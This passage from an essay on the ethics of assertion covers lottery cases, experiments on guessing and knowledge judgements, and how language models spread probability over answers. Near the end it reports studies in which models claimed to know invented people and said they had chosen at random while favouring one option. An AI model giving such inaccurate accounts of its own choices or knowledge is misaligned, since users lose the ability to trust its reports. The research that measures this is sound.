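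Lucy could tell Miriam "You're not going to win" before the lottery draw, or "You didn't win" after it, when neither of them has heard the result. The probability that the remark is true is the same either way. If only the second remark sounds wrong, Lucy may have been making a prediction with the first. If both sound fine as a rebuke, the purpose of the remark matters more than its tense.

### Reasonable mistakes

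Some critics of the knowledge norm point to speakers who are wrong through no fault of their own. If a newspaper misprints the winning ticket number as 412, a reader who says "Ticket 412 won" says something false and so does not know it, but nobody would blame the reader. Lackey and Douven conclude from cases like this that the norm requires only good grounds.

Benton replies that a person can break a rule and have an excuse. Williamson holds that an assertion that breaks the norm may still be reasonable when it is very probable on the speaker's evidence that the speaker knows what they assert. In experiments that Benton describes, about half of the participants denied that a person who had unintentionally broken a rule had broken it at all. When asked whether the person had broken it *unintentionally*, they said yes. Benton infers that people often deny the violation only to avoid seeming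 to blame someone.

Experiments have also produced a dispute over whether an assertion must be true. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* discusses a 2018 series by Markus Kneer in which participants tended to judge that people should assert statements that were in fact false. Follow-up studies found a flaw in the design, and once the researchers removed it, the results again favoured a norm that requires truth. These later results count against the reasonable-belief norm but fit both the truth norm and the knowledge norm.

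The distinction between breaking a norm and having an excuse for breaking it helps explain the contrast between the newspaper and the lottery. A newspaper reader can reasonably think they know the winner, so they have an excuse if the report is wrong. A speaker who has only the odds has no such excuse if they realise that the odds do not give them knowledge. The two statements can therefore deserve different treatment even though the lottery statement is slightly more probable.

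### What hedges add

Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle defend the knowledge norm with evidence from hedges. "The talk was about population ethics, I believe" is a weaker answer than "The talk was about population ethics." On their account, the plain answer commits the speaker to knowing that the talk was about population ethics, and the hedged one only to believing it.

Rival norms of assertion can be tested by adding what each one requires, such as reasonable belief, to a plain statement as a hedge. "Ticket 7 will lose, I reasonably believe" sounds weaker than "Ticket 7 will lose." If the plain statement required only reasonable belief, the hedge should make no difference. The test does not refute the truth norm, because "It's true that ticket 7 will lose" is not clearly weaker than the plain statement.

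Mandelkern and Dorst explain the contrast differently. A speaker who says "I think" could have said "I know", so the choice suggests that the speaker does not know. A plain statement leaves this open. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle respond with the example "The talk was about population ethics, or, at least, so I think." Here "at least" leaves open whether the speaker knows, but the answer still sounds weaker than a plain one.

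That response is a problem for Mandelkern and Dorst's explanation, but they can offer another. If plain assertions require speakers to present themselves as certain and hedged ones do not, plain assertions will sound stronger even when the speaker's evidence is the same. The hedging test is therefore stronger against Lackey's and Kvanvig's norms, which include no such requirement, than against Mandelkern and Dorst's view.

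Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle also conclude that belief must have a weaker norm than assertion, because otherwise adding "I believe" could not weaken a statement. Some philosophers reply that "believe" in a hedge means only a high degree of confidence, not full belief. But if Anna says "The talk was about population ethics, I believe", others can report that she believes it, and they seem to mean belief in the ordinary sense. If van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle are right, a person might properly believe that ticket 7 will lose and say "It will lose, I believe", but not be entitled to say simply "It will lose".

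### Using assertions as premises

People also combine what they hear from different speakers. Benton recounts an example by the philosopher Jonathan Adler in which one person says that either Miss Scarlett committed the murder or the weapon was a wrench. Another replies that the wrench was too heavy for her. The reply rules out the case where both are true, so it should make the first statement less probable. But hearers treat the reply as a further premise and conclude that only one of the two possibilities holds.

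Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 numbered tickets. One speaker, relying only on the odds, says "The winner is between 1 and 900", which has a probability of 0.9. Another, who has received a partial report of the draw, says that the winner is not among the first 800. A hearer who treats both statements as settled will conclude that the winner is between 801 and 900. But only half of the 200 remaining tickets are in that range, so the first statement now has a probability of 0.5.

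If the first speaker had known that the winner was between 1 and 900, for example from an earlier report, the conclusion would be safe. Hearers who routinely combine assertions therefore have good reason to want more than high probability. If a norm allowed every lottery statement, combining them would also lead hearers into Kyburg's paradox.

This argument supports a requirement stronger than probability, but it does not show that speakers always follow one. When Marta says "Joe will win", a sensible hearer will not base a long chain of reasoning on it.

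### Doing without a special norm

Some philosophers deny that assertion has its own norm. According to Benton, Peter Pagin suggests that general considerations such as prudence, etiquette and morality may explain the apparent requirements on assertion. Herman Cappelen thinks that assertion is not a useful category and that philosophers should study the broader category of sayings. Benton answers that anyone who takes this view still has to explain the evidence, such as the Moorean sentences and the pattern of challenges, and cannot just assume that other norms will explain it.

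General norms can explain quite a lot about lottery statements, at least. If a ticket holder asks about the result and someone who knows only the odds says "It lost", the holder may think the speaker has heard the result and throw the ticket away. Ordinary norms of honesty and care are enough to explain why that remark is wrong. Lucy's remark to Miriam does not mislead in this way, because both know the draw has not taken place.

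General norms are worse at explaining why "Ticket 7 will lose, but I don't know that it will" sounds wrong, since this sentence cannot make anyone think that the speaker has inside information. The explanation seems to require something specific to assertion, whether that is a need for knowledge or only for a show of certainty.

### What a speaker may say in a fair lottery

The table compares the replies a speaker could give in the 1,000-ticket lottery. It assumes that the odds alone cannot give knowledge or certainty, and that high probability makes a belief reasonable. The last column applies Mandelkern and Dorst's norm to each question separately.

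| Reply | Knowledge, position to know or certainty | Reasonable belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds: "Each ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hedge: "Ticket 7 will probably lose" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A denial: "Ticket 7 will lose" | No | Yes | Yes, if the question is whether it will win |
| A range: "The winner is between 1 and 900" | No | Yes, if 0.9 is high enough | Depends on how bold the speaker is and how the theory treats ties |
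| A single winner: "Ticket 7 will win" | No | No | Practically never |
| No answer: "I don't know" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the speaker has no informative belief to offer |

Unlike the other norms, Mandelkern and Dorst's favours asserting the strongest thing the speaker believes. Someone who thinks ticket 7 will lose should therefore answer "No" when asked whether it will win, and not just "I don't know". The other norms always allow the speaker to decline to answer.

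The norms also differ when the chances are uneven. If Claire has 500 of 2,000 tickets, Mandelkern and Dorst's norm permits "It'll be Claire". The reasonable-belief norm forbids it because the probability is only 0.25, but would permit it if she had 1,999 tickets. If the odds alone never give knowledge, the knowledge norm would forbid it even with 1,999 tickets, and a speaker could say only that Claire was almost certain to win.

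## Experiments on guessing and on lottery judgements

Much of the evidence for and against norms of assertion comes from philosophers' own sense of what people would say, and they often disagree. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have put similar questions to larger groups. Some asked people to guess the result of a random draw, and others asked whether someone in a story knows that a lottery ticket has lost. Few asked directly what the person in the story should say.

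### Guessing the colour of a ball

In *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) showed people pictures of boxes that each held 12 balls in four colours, with at least one ball of every colour. Participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn at random by completing the sentence "The ball drawn from the box will probably be". They could click on one or more of four colour buttons, which allowed 15 possible answers. Of the 98 US residents who took part, 34 failed an attention check, leaving 64 who each made guesses about 13 boxes.

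The table combines these results with the plainer summary that Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, gives of the same experiment.

| Balls of each colour | Usual answer | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | All four colours (almost everyone) | 1 |
| 4, 3, 3, 2 | The three commonest colours | 0.83 |
| 5, 3, 3, 1 | The commonest colour, or the three commonest | 0.42 or 0.92 |
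| 6, 3, 2, 1 | The commonest colour (about half), or the two commonest (about half) | 0.5 or 0.75 |
| 6, 4, 1, 1 | The two commonest colours | 0.83 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | The commonest colour | 0.75 |

Almost all the guesses (98%) satisfied the strict version of filtering, which requires a guess that includes one colour to include every more common colour too. Random clicking would have satisfied it 41% of the time.

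When the colours were equally common, almost everyone gave the trivial answer, although it took the most clicks. Changing the colour of one ball, which turns 3-3-3-3 into 4-3-3-2, made most people leave out the rarest colour. But with so few balls, even the smallest change is large. The rarest colour becomes half as likely as the most common, a much greater difference than worn balls would make in a lottery.

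The experiment shows which possibilities people pick when they have to guess, but not whether they would assert "It will be red" without a hedge. Participants clicked a button rather than asserting anything, they knew they were guessing, and nobody was relying on their answers. The sentence also already contained the hedge "probably".

### A guess as a summary of the chances

Quillien and colleagues explain these choices with what they call a compression model, in which a guess is a short summary of all the speaker's probabilities. The model assumes that a listener who hears "red or green" takes those two colours to be equally likely, and each of them γ (gamma) times as likely as any colour the speaker left out. The best guess brings the listener's probabilities closest to the speaker's.

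The model measures the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all colours of P × ln(P/Q)

P is the probability the speaker assigns to a colour, and Q is the probability the listener would infer. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. The best-fitting value of γ was almost exactly 2. The table uses this value for a box with five red balls, three green, three yellow and one blue.

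| Guess | Inferred chances of red, green, yellow and blue | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.056 |
| Red or green | 0.33, 0.33, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.065 |
| Red, green or yellow | 0.29, 0.29, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.046 |
| Any of the four | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.121 |

"Red or green" is a worse summary than either "red" or "red, green or yellow", because it suggests that green is twice as likely as yellow when the two are equally likely. This matches the results for the 5-3-3-1 box, where few people named exactly two colours.

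Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, which weighs accuracy against informativeness, has trouble accounting for this pattern. For this box, it makes "red or green" the best answer when *J* is between 3.57 and 6.55. Under the formula, anyone who prefers "red" to "red or green" must have a *J* above 6.55, and so must also prefer "red or green" to the three-colour answer. The formula therefore does not allow one person to rank "red or green" last of the three.

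A group could still avoid the middle answer if some members had a low *J* and others a high one. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which 77 people rated ready-made guesses on a scale from 1 to 9. Some individuals rated both a short guess and a long one higher than a guess of intermediate length, which a single value of *J* cannot explain.

### Which model fits better?

For the group as a whole, the compression model fitted the button experiment better. Its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the share of people who chose each answer, compared with 0.93 for Dorst and Mandelkern's formula. The formula did badly on the even box, where hardly anyone left out a colour. At the best-fitting *J* of about 3, naming all four colours has a value of 1 and naming any three 0.99, so the formula predicts that many people will leave one out.

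The results for individuals were different. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula best described 27 participants and the compression model 15. Another seven seemed to name every colour that had at least a certain number of balls, and the remaining 15 were hard to classify. Some people always clicked on only the most common colour, which saves effort and which the formula can reproduce with a high *J*. With only 13 guesses per person, such classifications are uncertain. When Quillien and colleagues simulated people who followed the compression model, one standard measure wrongly assigned 64% of them to the formula. The researchers used a different measure for their own counts.

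In the rating experiment, the compression model described 26 people and the formula described 13, but about half of the participants gave higher ratings to more probable guesses. These people gave the trivial answer the highest rating even when one colour dominated the box. Quillien and colleagues suggest that people asked to rate guesses may fall back on probability because it is the only standard they can name. People may therefore endorse answers that they would not give themselves.

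The two theories also differ on large lotteries. If listeners interpreted a list of tickets in the same way as a list of colours, with γ at 2, the best answer under the compression model for the fair 1,000-ticket lottery would be the trivial "some ticket will win". The trivial answer would also be best for the lottery with worn balls and for the list of ten nearly equal options. In all three cases, the best answer under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, with *J* at 12, is more likely to be wrong than right. The compression model's answers seem closer to what a person would say, though nobody has tested the model with so many possibilities.

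### What listeners infer

Quillien and colleagues also tested whether listeners can infer from a guess what the guesser had seen. They showed 36 people two boxes and a guess by someone called Bill, and asked which box Bill had been looking at. The average answers agreed well with predictions based on how people in the button experiment had guessed (a correlation of 0.81). Listeners drew strong conclusions even when Bill named all four colours, an answer that was bound to be true for either box.

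A trivial answer such as "It could be any of them" can therefore be useful. It rules out no ticket, but the listener learns from it that the speaker has no favourite. The result also supports the worry that listing 402 tickets in a fair lottery would mislead listeners about the chances.

In another experiment, 98 people compared two estimates after learning the correct answer. Told that the United Nations has 193 member states, 76% thought "165 to 185" was a better estimate than "40 to 300", although only the second range includes 193. People also tend to give narrow ranges themselves. Quillien and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were asked for ranges they were 95% sure contained the right answer, but only about 45% did.

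These findings show that people will sacrifice some accuracy to be informative, but the findings apply poorly to lotteries. An estimate of 185 is nearly right if the answer is 193, but someone who names ticket 411 is wrong if ticket 412 wins.

### Confidence depends on the strongest rival

How sure people feel about an outcome can depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the alternatives, even if the outcome's own probability stays the same. Windschitl and Wells (1998), in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, asked people to imagine a raffle in which they held 21 of the 88 tickets. In one version, the other five players held similar numbers of tickets, and in the other, one player held 52. The chance of winning was 24% in both, but people felt more confident when the other tickets were spread more evenly.

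The table shows this result and three others. The effect size is the difference between the two average ratings, divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

| Outcome | Rivals spread out | One strong rival | Average ratings | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning with 21 of 88 raffle tickets | 14, 13, 15, 12 and 13 tickets | 52, 6, 2, 2 and 5 tickets | 6.1 and 5.3 (scale 0–10) | 0.42 |
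| Drawing one of 2 chocolate-chip cookies from a jar of 9 | Seven other kinds, one of each | 7 oatmeal cookies | 4.2 and 3.1 (scale 0–10) | 0.64 |
| Randy, who cleans 30 of 50 classrooms, having cleaned a particular one | Others clean 7, 5, 5 and 3 | One other cleans 20 | 13.9 and 11.9 (21-point scale) | 0.93 |
| A hurricane with a 27% chance of hitting the reader's town | Six other places, at 3% to 17% | Two other places, at 70% and 3% | 7.0 and 6.1 (concern, scale 1–9) | 0.57 |

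In the first three cases, the ratings used verbal labels from "impossible" to "certain". Windschitl and Wells asked separate groups for percentages instead, and found no significant effect in these groups. Windschitl and Wells conclude that people calculate the chances correctly but also have a quicker, more intuitive sense of certainty, which depends on how an outcome compares with its strongest single rival. The contrast between words and percentages is less firm than this suggests, because it was statistically significant only in the cookie experiment.

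The effect also influenced a real choice. Eighty people chose between two raffles, each with 25 places and a $20 prize. In one, a single entrant held seven places. The other raffle was chosen by 65% of participants, although their chance of winning was 1 in 25 in both. One participant explained that their chances seemed better "when everyone was even."

If this carries over to large lotteries, an even spread may make people more reluctant to say that a ticket will lose. No competitor stands out in a fair lottery, so ticket 7 may seem to have a better chance than it would if someone else held half the tickets, even if its actual chance were the same. Windschitl and Wells did not test this. They asked about events with probabilities between 4% and 60%, whereas a ticket in a large lottery is nearly certain to lose. Even if the effect did occur, it would help to explain the reluctance without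 justifying it, because ticket 7's chance of losing does not depend on how the other tickets are divided among their holders.

### Knowledge and justified belief

Several experiments have tested the claim that people can know a ticket has lost from a news report but not from the odds. In the simplest, Turri and Friedman (2013, *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries*) told 45 people about Lois, who declines to buy a lottery ticket at a grocery store because she does not want "a losing lottery ticket". In the story, the ticket is indeed a loser. Asked whether Lois "knows" or "only believes" this, 91% chose "only believes", but 80% said she was justified in believing it.

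In a second experiment, with 143 people, the odds and the news carried the same risk of error. Ellen concludes that her lottery ticket has lost, either because its chance of winning was 1 in 10 million or because a newscaster announced a different number. In one version of the newscaster case, she also recalls that newscasters misreport the number 1 time in 10 million. In *Lottery judgments*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018) later asked similar questions about a ticket holder called Harry.

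| Experiment | Basis for the belief | "Knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Turri and Friedman | Lois relies on the odds | 9% |
| Turri and Friedman | Ellen relies on odds of 1 in 10 million | 20% |
| Turri and Friedman | Ellen relies on the news, with a 1 in 10 million chance of error | 66% |
| Turri and Friedman | Ellen relies on the news, with no mention of error | 80% |
| Ebert and colleagues | Harry relies on odds of 1 in 14 million | 16% |

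These answers largely confirm the intuition behind DeRose's newspaper example. They also count against the idea that people deny knowledge simply because they see a chance of error. In the two Ellen stories that mentioned the figure of 1 in 10 million, similar shares of people saw such a chance (88% for the odds and 90% for the news), but the answers about knowledge differed greatly between the two stories.

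People deny knowledge more often in some stories than in others. In another experiment by Turri and Friedman, with 242 people, a statistician tells Abigail that the serial number on a ten-dollar bill is "99.999999% certain to lose" if played in the lottery. She replies flatly that it will not win, and 50% of participants said she knew this. When the story was about whether the serial number was Barack Obama's phone number, 63% credited her with knowledge. Turri and Friedman suggest that lotteries trigger the cliché "you never know". That may be part of the reason people deny knowledge in lottery stories, but it does not explain why so many more participants credited Abigail with knowledge than Ellen, since both stories involve a lottery. The statistician's use of the word "certain" may have contributed to the difference, although answers were also more favourable than in Ellen's case when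 Turri and Friedman described the odds differently.

People were much more willing to call a lottery belief justified. In a survey by Ebert and colleagues, 83% said that Harry was justified in believing from the odds that his ticket had lost, compared with 96% when he had heard the winning numbers on the news. Nagel warns that participants may take "justified" to mean that the belief is sensible to act on. This is a real problem in Lois's case, because she is deciding whether to buy a ticket, but less of one in Harry's, since he has no decision to make.

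People might also call the belief justified because they confuse "the ticket has lost" with "the ticket has very likely lost". Ebert and colleagues tested this by first asking some participants about the second, weaker statement. Averaged over all the kinds of evidence, 88% of this group then said that believing the ticket had lost was justified, compared with 90% of those who had not seen the weaker statement. The result supports philosophers who hold that lottery beliefs are reasonable but are not knowledge, at least as an account of how people ordinarily use these words.

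### Larger lotteries and rigged ones

Ebert and colleagues also varied the odds. When a raffle ticket had a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, 82% of participants said that its holder was justified in believing it had lost, and 14% said that he knew it had. When the chance was 1 in 10⁸⁰, the figures were 97% and 17%. Longer odds made people more willing to call the belief justified but had no significant effect on whether they called it knowledge. This would be expected if people link justification to probability but think that knowledge requires something else.

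None of these experiments compared an even lottery with an uneven one while keeping everything else the same. The closest ones used stories in which a ticket holder learns that the mafia has rigged the draw.

| Experiment | "Knows", from the odds alone | "Knows", rigged draw |
|---|---|---|
| Turri and Friedman | 27% | 14% |
| Ebert and colleagues | 16–17% | 24% |
| Friedman and Turri (2015), as Ebert and colleagues report it | 14% | 35% |

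The difference in the first row was not statistically significant, but Ebert and colleagues found a significant increase. The wording of the stories may explain this conflict. In Turri and Friedman's story, the rigging leaves anyone outside the mafia with a 1 in 10 million chance, the same as in the ordinary lottery. In the story used by Ebert and colleagues, the rigging reduces any one ticket's chance from 1 in 14 million to 1 in 100 million.

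But most people in all three experiments still denied that the holder knew. This agrees with Baumann's remark that unequal chances change little. It also counts against the view that people deny knowledge only because nothing explains why the ticket lost, since a rigged draw would help to explain it. Nelkin could reply that the report about the mafia, unlike an announcement of the winning number, is not connected to the actual result.

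### What should the ticket holder say?

Most of these experiments tested judgements about knowledge or justification, so they are only indirect evidence about assertion. In *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, Turri (2016) asked about assertion directly. The 209 participants each read one of four short stories in which someone asks Janice a question. In two stories the question is whether her lottery ticket is a loser, and in the other two it is whether her French beret contains a certain kind of fibre. Janice's research then gives her a probability of 99%, either for tickets or berets in general or for her own. Participants rated several statements, including "Janice should say that her lottery ticket is a loser," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

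| What Janice finds out | "Should say" | "Knows" | "Has good evidence" | Average estimate of the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of all lottery tickets lose | 3.84 | 3.24 | 5.52 | 98.2% |
| Her own numbers are 99% likely to lose | 5.06 | 4.62 | 5.81 | 98.0% |
| 99% of all French berets contain the fibre | 5.58 | 4.75 | 6.15 | 95.7% |
| Her own beret is 99% likely to contain it | 6.00 | 5.55 | 6.27 | 97.5% |

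For the ordinary lottery ticket, the average answer about what Janice should say was just below the midpoint of 4, and 4 was the most common answer. People were undecided about the flat assertion, though they thought it about 98% likely to be true and agreed that she had good evidence. They were also reluctant to accept the statement themselves, giving "It's true that Janice's lottery ticket is a loser" an average of only 3.58.

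The beret stories show that people do not always object to assertions based on statistics about a whole group. People seemed to accept a general figure of 99% as enough reason for Janice to say that her beret contained the fibre. This is a problem for the view that people are reluctant to make assertions about lotteries because they distrust statistical evidence in general. Smith's account might fit these results better, since a beret without a fibre that nearly all berets contain could seem to need an explanation, whereas a winning ticket does not.

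Turri emphasises the difference between general information and information about the particular item, and compares it with an experiment in which a taxi destroys a rose garden. People were less willing to say that jurors knew a Blue cab was responsible when 80% of the cabs on the road were Blue than when video analysis showed that this cab was 80% likely to be Blue. The contrast is less clear in the lottery case. In a fair lottery, Janice could learn no more from analysing her own numbers than from the general odds, so some participants may have assumed that she had found something unusual about them.

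Participants who thought that Janice should make the statement also tended to say that she knew it. Their answers about whether she should make it and whether it was true together accounted for 61% of the variation in their answers about knowledge. Their ratings of her evidence explained no significant further variation. This pattern fits the knowledge norm better than a norm that requires only good evidence, but it doesn't show that people decide what Janice should say by asking what she knows. They might decide both what she should say and what she knows by asking whether the ticket has lost.

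The word "should" also makes the ratings hard to interpret, because the knowledge norm concerns only what a speaker may say. A participant who thought Janice was free either to call her ticket a loser or to keep quiet might well have chosen the midpoint. A more direct test would be to ask whether it would be wrong for her to call it a loser. The dispute over Kneer's experiments on false assertions has already shown how much such judgements can depend on the design of the experiment.

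Even a clear majority would not settle which norm is correct. Ordinary speakers share the practice of assertion, so their judgements are relevant to its rules in a way that they are not to the rules of probability. But people can misapply rules they accept. In the experiment with Kirk Way, more than half of the people preferred one of two raffles that gave them the same chance of winning.

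## How language models spread probability over answers

Researchers can only ask people how confident they are, but with a language model they can also read the probabilities behind its answers, or estimate them by asking the same question many times. These probabilities are rarely equal, and it is not obvious what they are probabilities of.

### From tokens to answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. As Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, the model takes a sequence of tokens, computes a score for every token that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process. In their example, the question "Who directed Fight Club?"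 might produce "David" and then "Fincher".

The probability of one wording of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But "Fincher", "David Fincher" and "It was David Fincher" are the same answer, so the probability of any one wording understates the probability of the answer. Semantic entropy, a method from 2023 and 2024, accounts for this. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes how researchers sample several replies, group those with the same meaning, add up the probabilities within each group, and measure how spread out the probability is across the groups. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the 2024 version can instead count the replies in each group, which works even if the model's probabilities are hidden. Later work found that both versions underestimate the spread.

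The spread also depends on a setting called the temperature, *T*, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 at a temperature of 2. With θ at 0.8, the odds rule discards the third answer at the low temperature but not at the original one, although the model is the same. An exactly even distribution stays even at every temperature above zero.

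### Output probability and credence

Keeling and Street describe three ways to measure a model's credence. Researchers can ask the model to state a percentage, ask it the same question 100 times and count the answers, or read the probability it assigns to "True" after "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. They add that these methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them.

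Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a definition. It uses the replies to the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and ignores every reply that is neither a yes nor a no:

credence in *p* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

P(yes) covers all the ways of agreeing, including "sure" and "indeed". If these have a combined probability of 0.54, the ways of disagreeing have 0.06 and evasive replies have the remaining 0.40, the credence is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9. Hofweber and colleagues do not count replies such as "I am quite sure that *p*" as a separate way of agreeing. The strength of a model's wording ought to match its credence, so it should not help define that credence.

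They also argue that a model trained only to continue text has no beliefs, because its internal states need only match the text, whether or not the text is true. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, and the model's credences should then obey the laws of probability. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) rejects several arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, and treats the question as empirical.

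Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to treating a model's output probabilities as its credences. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who wants to predict a toss correctly should always say heads. An ideal predictor would therefore give "heads" an output probability of 1 while having a credence of only 0.6. Wagner and Abend think researchers who call such a model overconfident are confusing its output probability with its credence. They recommend asking the model to state the probabilities, although they concede that stated probabilities are often inaccurate too.

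Their objection creates a problem for the definition. A model that aims at accuracy should answer "no" when asked whether a given ticket will win the fair lottery. By Hofweber and colleagues' formula, it would then have zero credence in each of the 1,000 tickets winning, although one of them must win. If the model has to name a ticket, naming ticket 7 every time is right once in 1,000 draws on average, as often as picking at random. So even an output probability of 1 for "ticket 7" would not show that the model treats ticket 7 as more likely to win than the others.

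### Measuring evenness

Three measures describe how far a distribution is from even. The largest probability is the simplest. The second is the entropy divided by its maximum, where the entropy is

*H* = −(sum over all answers of P × ln P)

The entropy *H* of a distribution over *n* answers is at most ln *n*, and only an even distribution reaches that maximum. The third measure is *e* to the power of *H*, the effective number of options. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compares it to the number of sides on a fair die that would be equally hard to predict.

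For ten equally probable answers, each adds 0.1 × 2.303 to the entropy, so the total is 2.303 and the effective number is 10. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) provide an uneven example in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. They asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9 and read the probabilities of the first token. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave two digits probabilities of 0.662 and 0.3125 and shared the remaining 0.026 among the other eight. The two leading digits add 0.273 and 0.363 to the entropy and the others add about 0.116, for a total of 0.753. This is 0.33 of the maximum, 2.303. The effective number is *e* to the power of 0.753, or 2.1, so the model's answer is about as hard to predict as a fair coin toss.

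| Ten answers | Largest probability | Entropy ÷ maximum | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly even | 0.100 | 1 | 10 |
| The ten-option list, from 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.997 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B before instruction training | 0.135 | 0.98 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B as released for use | 0.662 | 0.33 | 2.1 |

No single figure determines what the belief rules permit. If one answer has a probability of 0.5 and nine others share the rest equally, the first is nine times as probable as any other, and a person following the odds rule at θ = 0.8 would believe it. Yet the effective number is 6, which suggests a fairly even spread.

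### Asking for a random choice

Models do very badly when asked to choose evenly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, sent each request to GPT-4o 200 times. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, read the output probabilities of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek for ten games of chance and random choices.

| Request | Model | Favourite | Its share | Even share |
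|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole number from 1 to 100 | GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| A whole number from 1 to 10 | GPT-4o | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| A letter | GPT-4o | G | 47% | 4% |
| A coin flip | GPT-4o | Heads | 85% | 50% |
| A roll of a fair die | GPT-4.1 | 4 | 92% | 17% |

Explicitly asking a model to choose fairly does not reliably make it spread probability more evenly. When Toney-Wails and Wails told DeepSeek to choose a playing card at random, the average probability of its answer rose from 0.6 to 0.994. They sampled each prompt only five times, so these figures are rough.

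Newer models have the same problem. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to choose one of four computer servers to inspect, adding that "each server should be selected with equal probability". If the choice were even, an attacker who knew the pattern would succeed 75% of the time. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, the attacker would succeed 99.9% of the time, because the model almost never inspected one of the servers. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested used some characters far too often when writing "random" strings.

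Some results are better. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi-k2.5 chose almost evenly among the whole numbers from −10 to 10 when asked in English, but always gave the same number when asked in Chinese. Most models chose almost evenly when picking a four-digit PIN. Gu and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose reasonably evenly if the prompt listed all its earlier choices.

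Raising the temperature hardly helps. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to give one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. In some tests, the scores behind the two answers differed by as much as 14 units. Turning such a gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

The same model can still describe the distribution it fails to follow. GPT-4o gave the first answer all 200 times when asked to choose, but correctly wrote 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the probabilities. Across five such tasks, Jang and colleagues measured the share of the probability that would have to move to match the target. This share averaged 0.52 when the model chose an answer and 0.03 when it described the probabilities.

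This failure matters for quizzes, simulations and security patrols, but it has little to do with assertion, because a model that says "42" when asked for a random number is not making a claim. The same model could accurately describe a fair lottery by stating the odds, which is the safe reply. An observer who has seen the figures would have good evidence for saying that GPT-4o will probably pick 7.

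An exception appears in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which studied models that had to choose between two options, such as a man and a woman, and said that they had chosen at random. In most tests, the models favoured one option wherever it stood in the list. In these cases, "I chose at random" was a misleading assertion about the choice.

### Favouring an answer without evidence

A different failure occurs when someone wants a true answer and the model concentrates its probability on one answer, although the available evidence favours none over the others. This failure does bear on assertion, because a hearer will take the answer as information about the world.

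*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tests a nearly pure case of evenly spread evidence. Its model assigns probabilities to the options on a list instead of writing text. The researchers gave it a list of identical options and an unrelated text, so the input provided no reason to favour any position. With three or five options, the probabilities stayed close to even. With twelve, the original version of the model gave one position up to 2.17 times its equal share, a probability of about 0.18. The test used only 120 texts, and the paper calls the result inconclusive.

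Chat models face a similar situation when asked about something that does not exist. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) asked models whether they knew various people, some of whom had invented names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to know 5.1% of the invented people, GPT-5.6 Luna 14.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 19.9%. These figures count claims, not probabilities, but they show the failure in its most harmful form, because the models claimed knowledge, rather than just guessing, about people for whom no evidence can exist.

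A stated probability sometimes keeps readers from relying on a wrong answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that had to give a date its source articles did not contain. It answered 15 August, with a stated probability of 0.2, when the right answer was 15 July. Even if the articles had narrowed the date to one month, spreading the probability evenly would have given each day only about 0.03. Still, a reader who sees the 0.2 knows not to rely on the date. Without that figure, the answer would have been a flat assertion that was probably false by the model's own estimate.

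### Repeated answers to factual questions

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often a model's answers all agree. The main test sampled ten answers, at a temperature of 1, to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed around common misconceptions. A method that compares wording put all ten answers in a single group for 40% of the questions. A method that compares meanings more loosely did so for 79%.

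Ten matching answers suggest a high output probability, since an answer with a probability of 0.74 would appear ten times in a row only about once in 20 attempts. But every question with ten matching answers had a measured spread of zero, so the spread could not separate correct answers from wrong ones. The entropy of the individual tokens separated them slightly better than chance. This entropy can remain high when a model varies its wording but not its answer.

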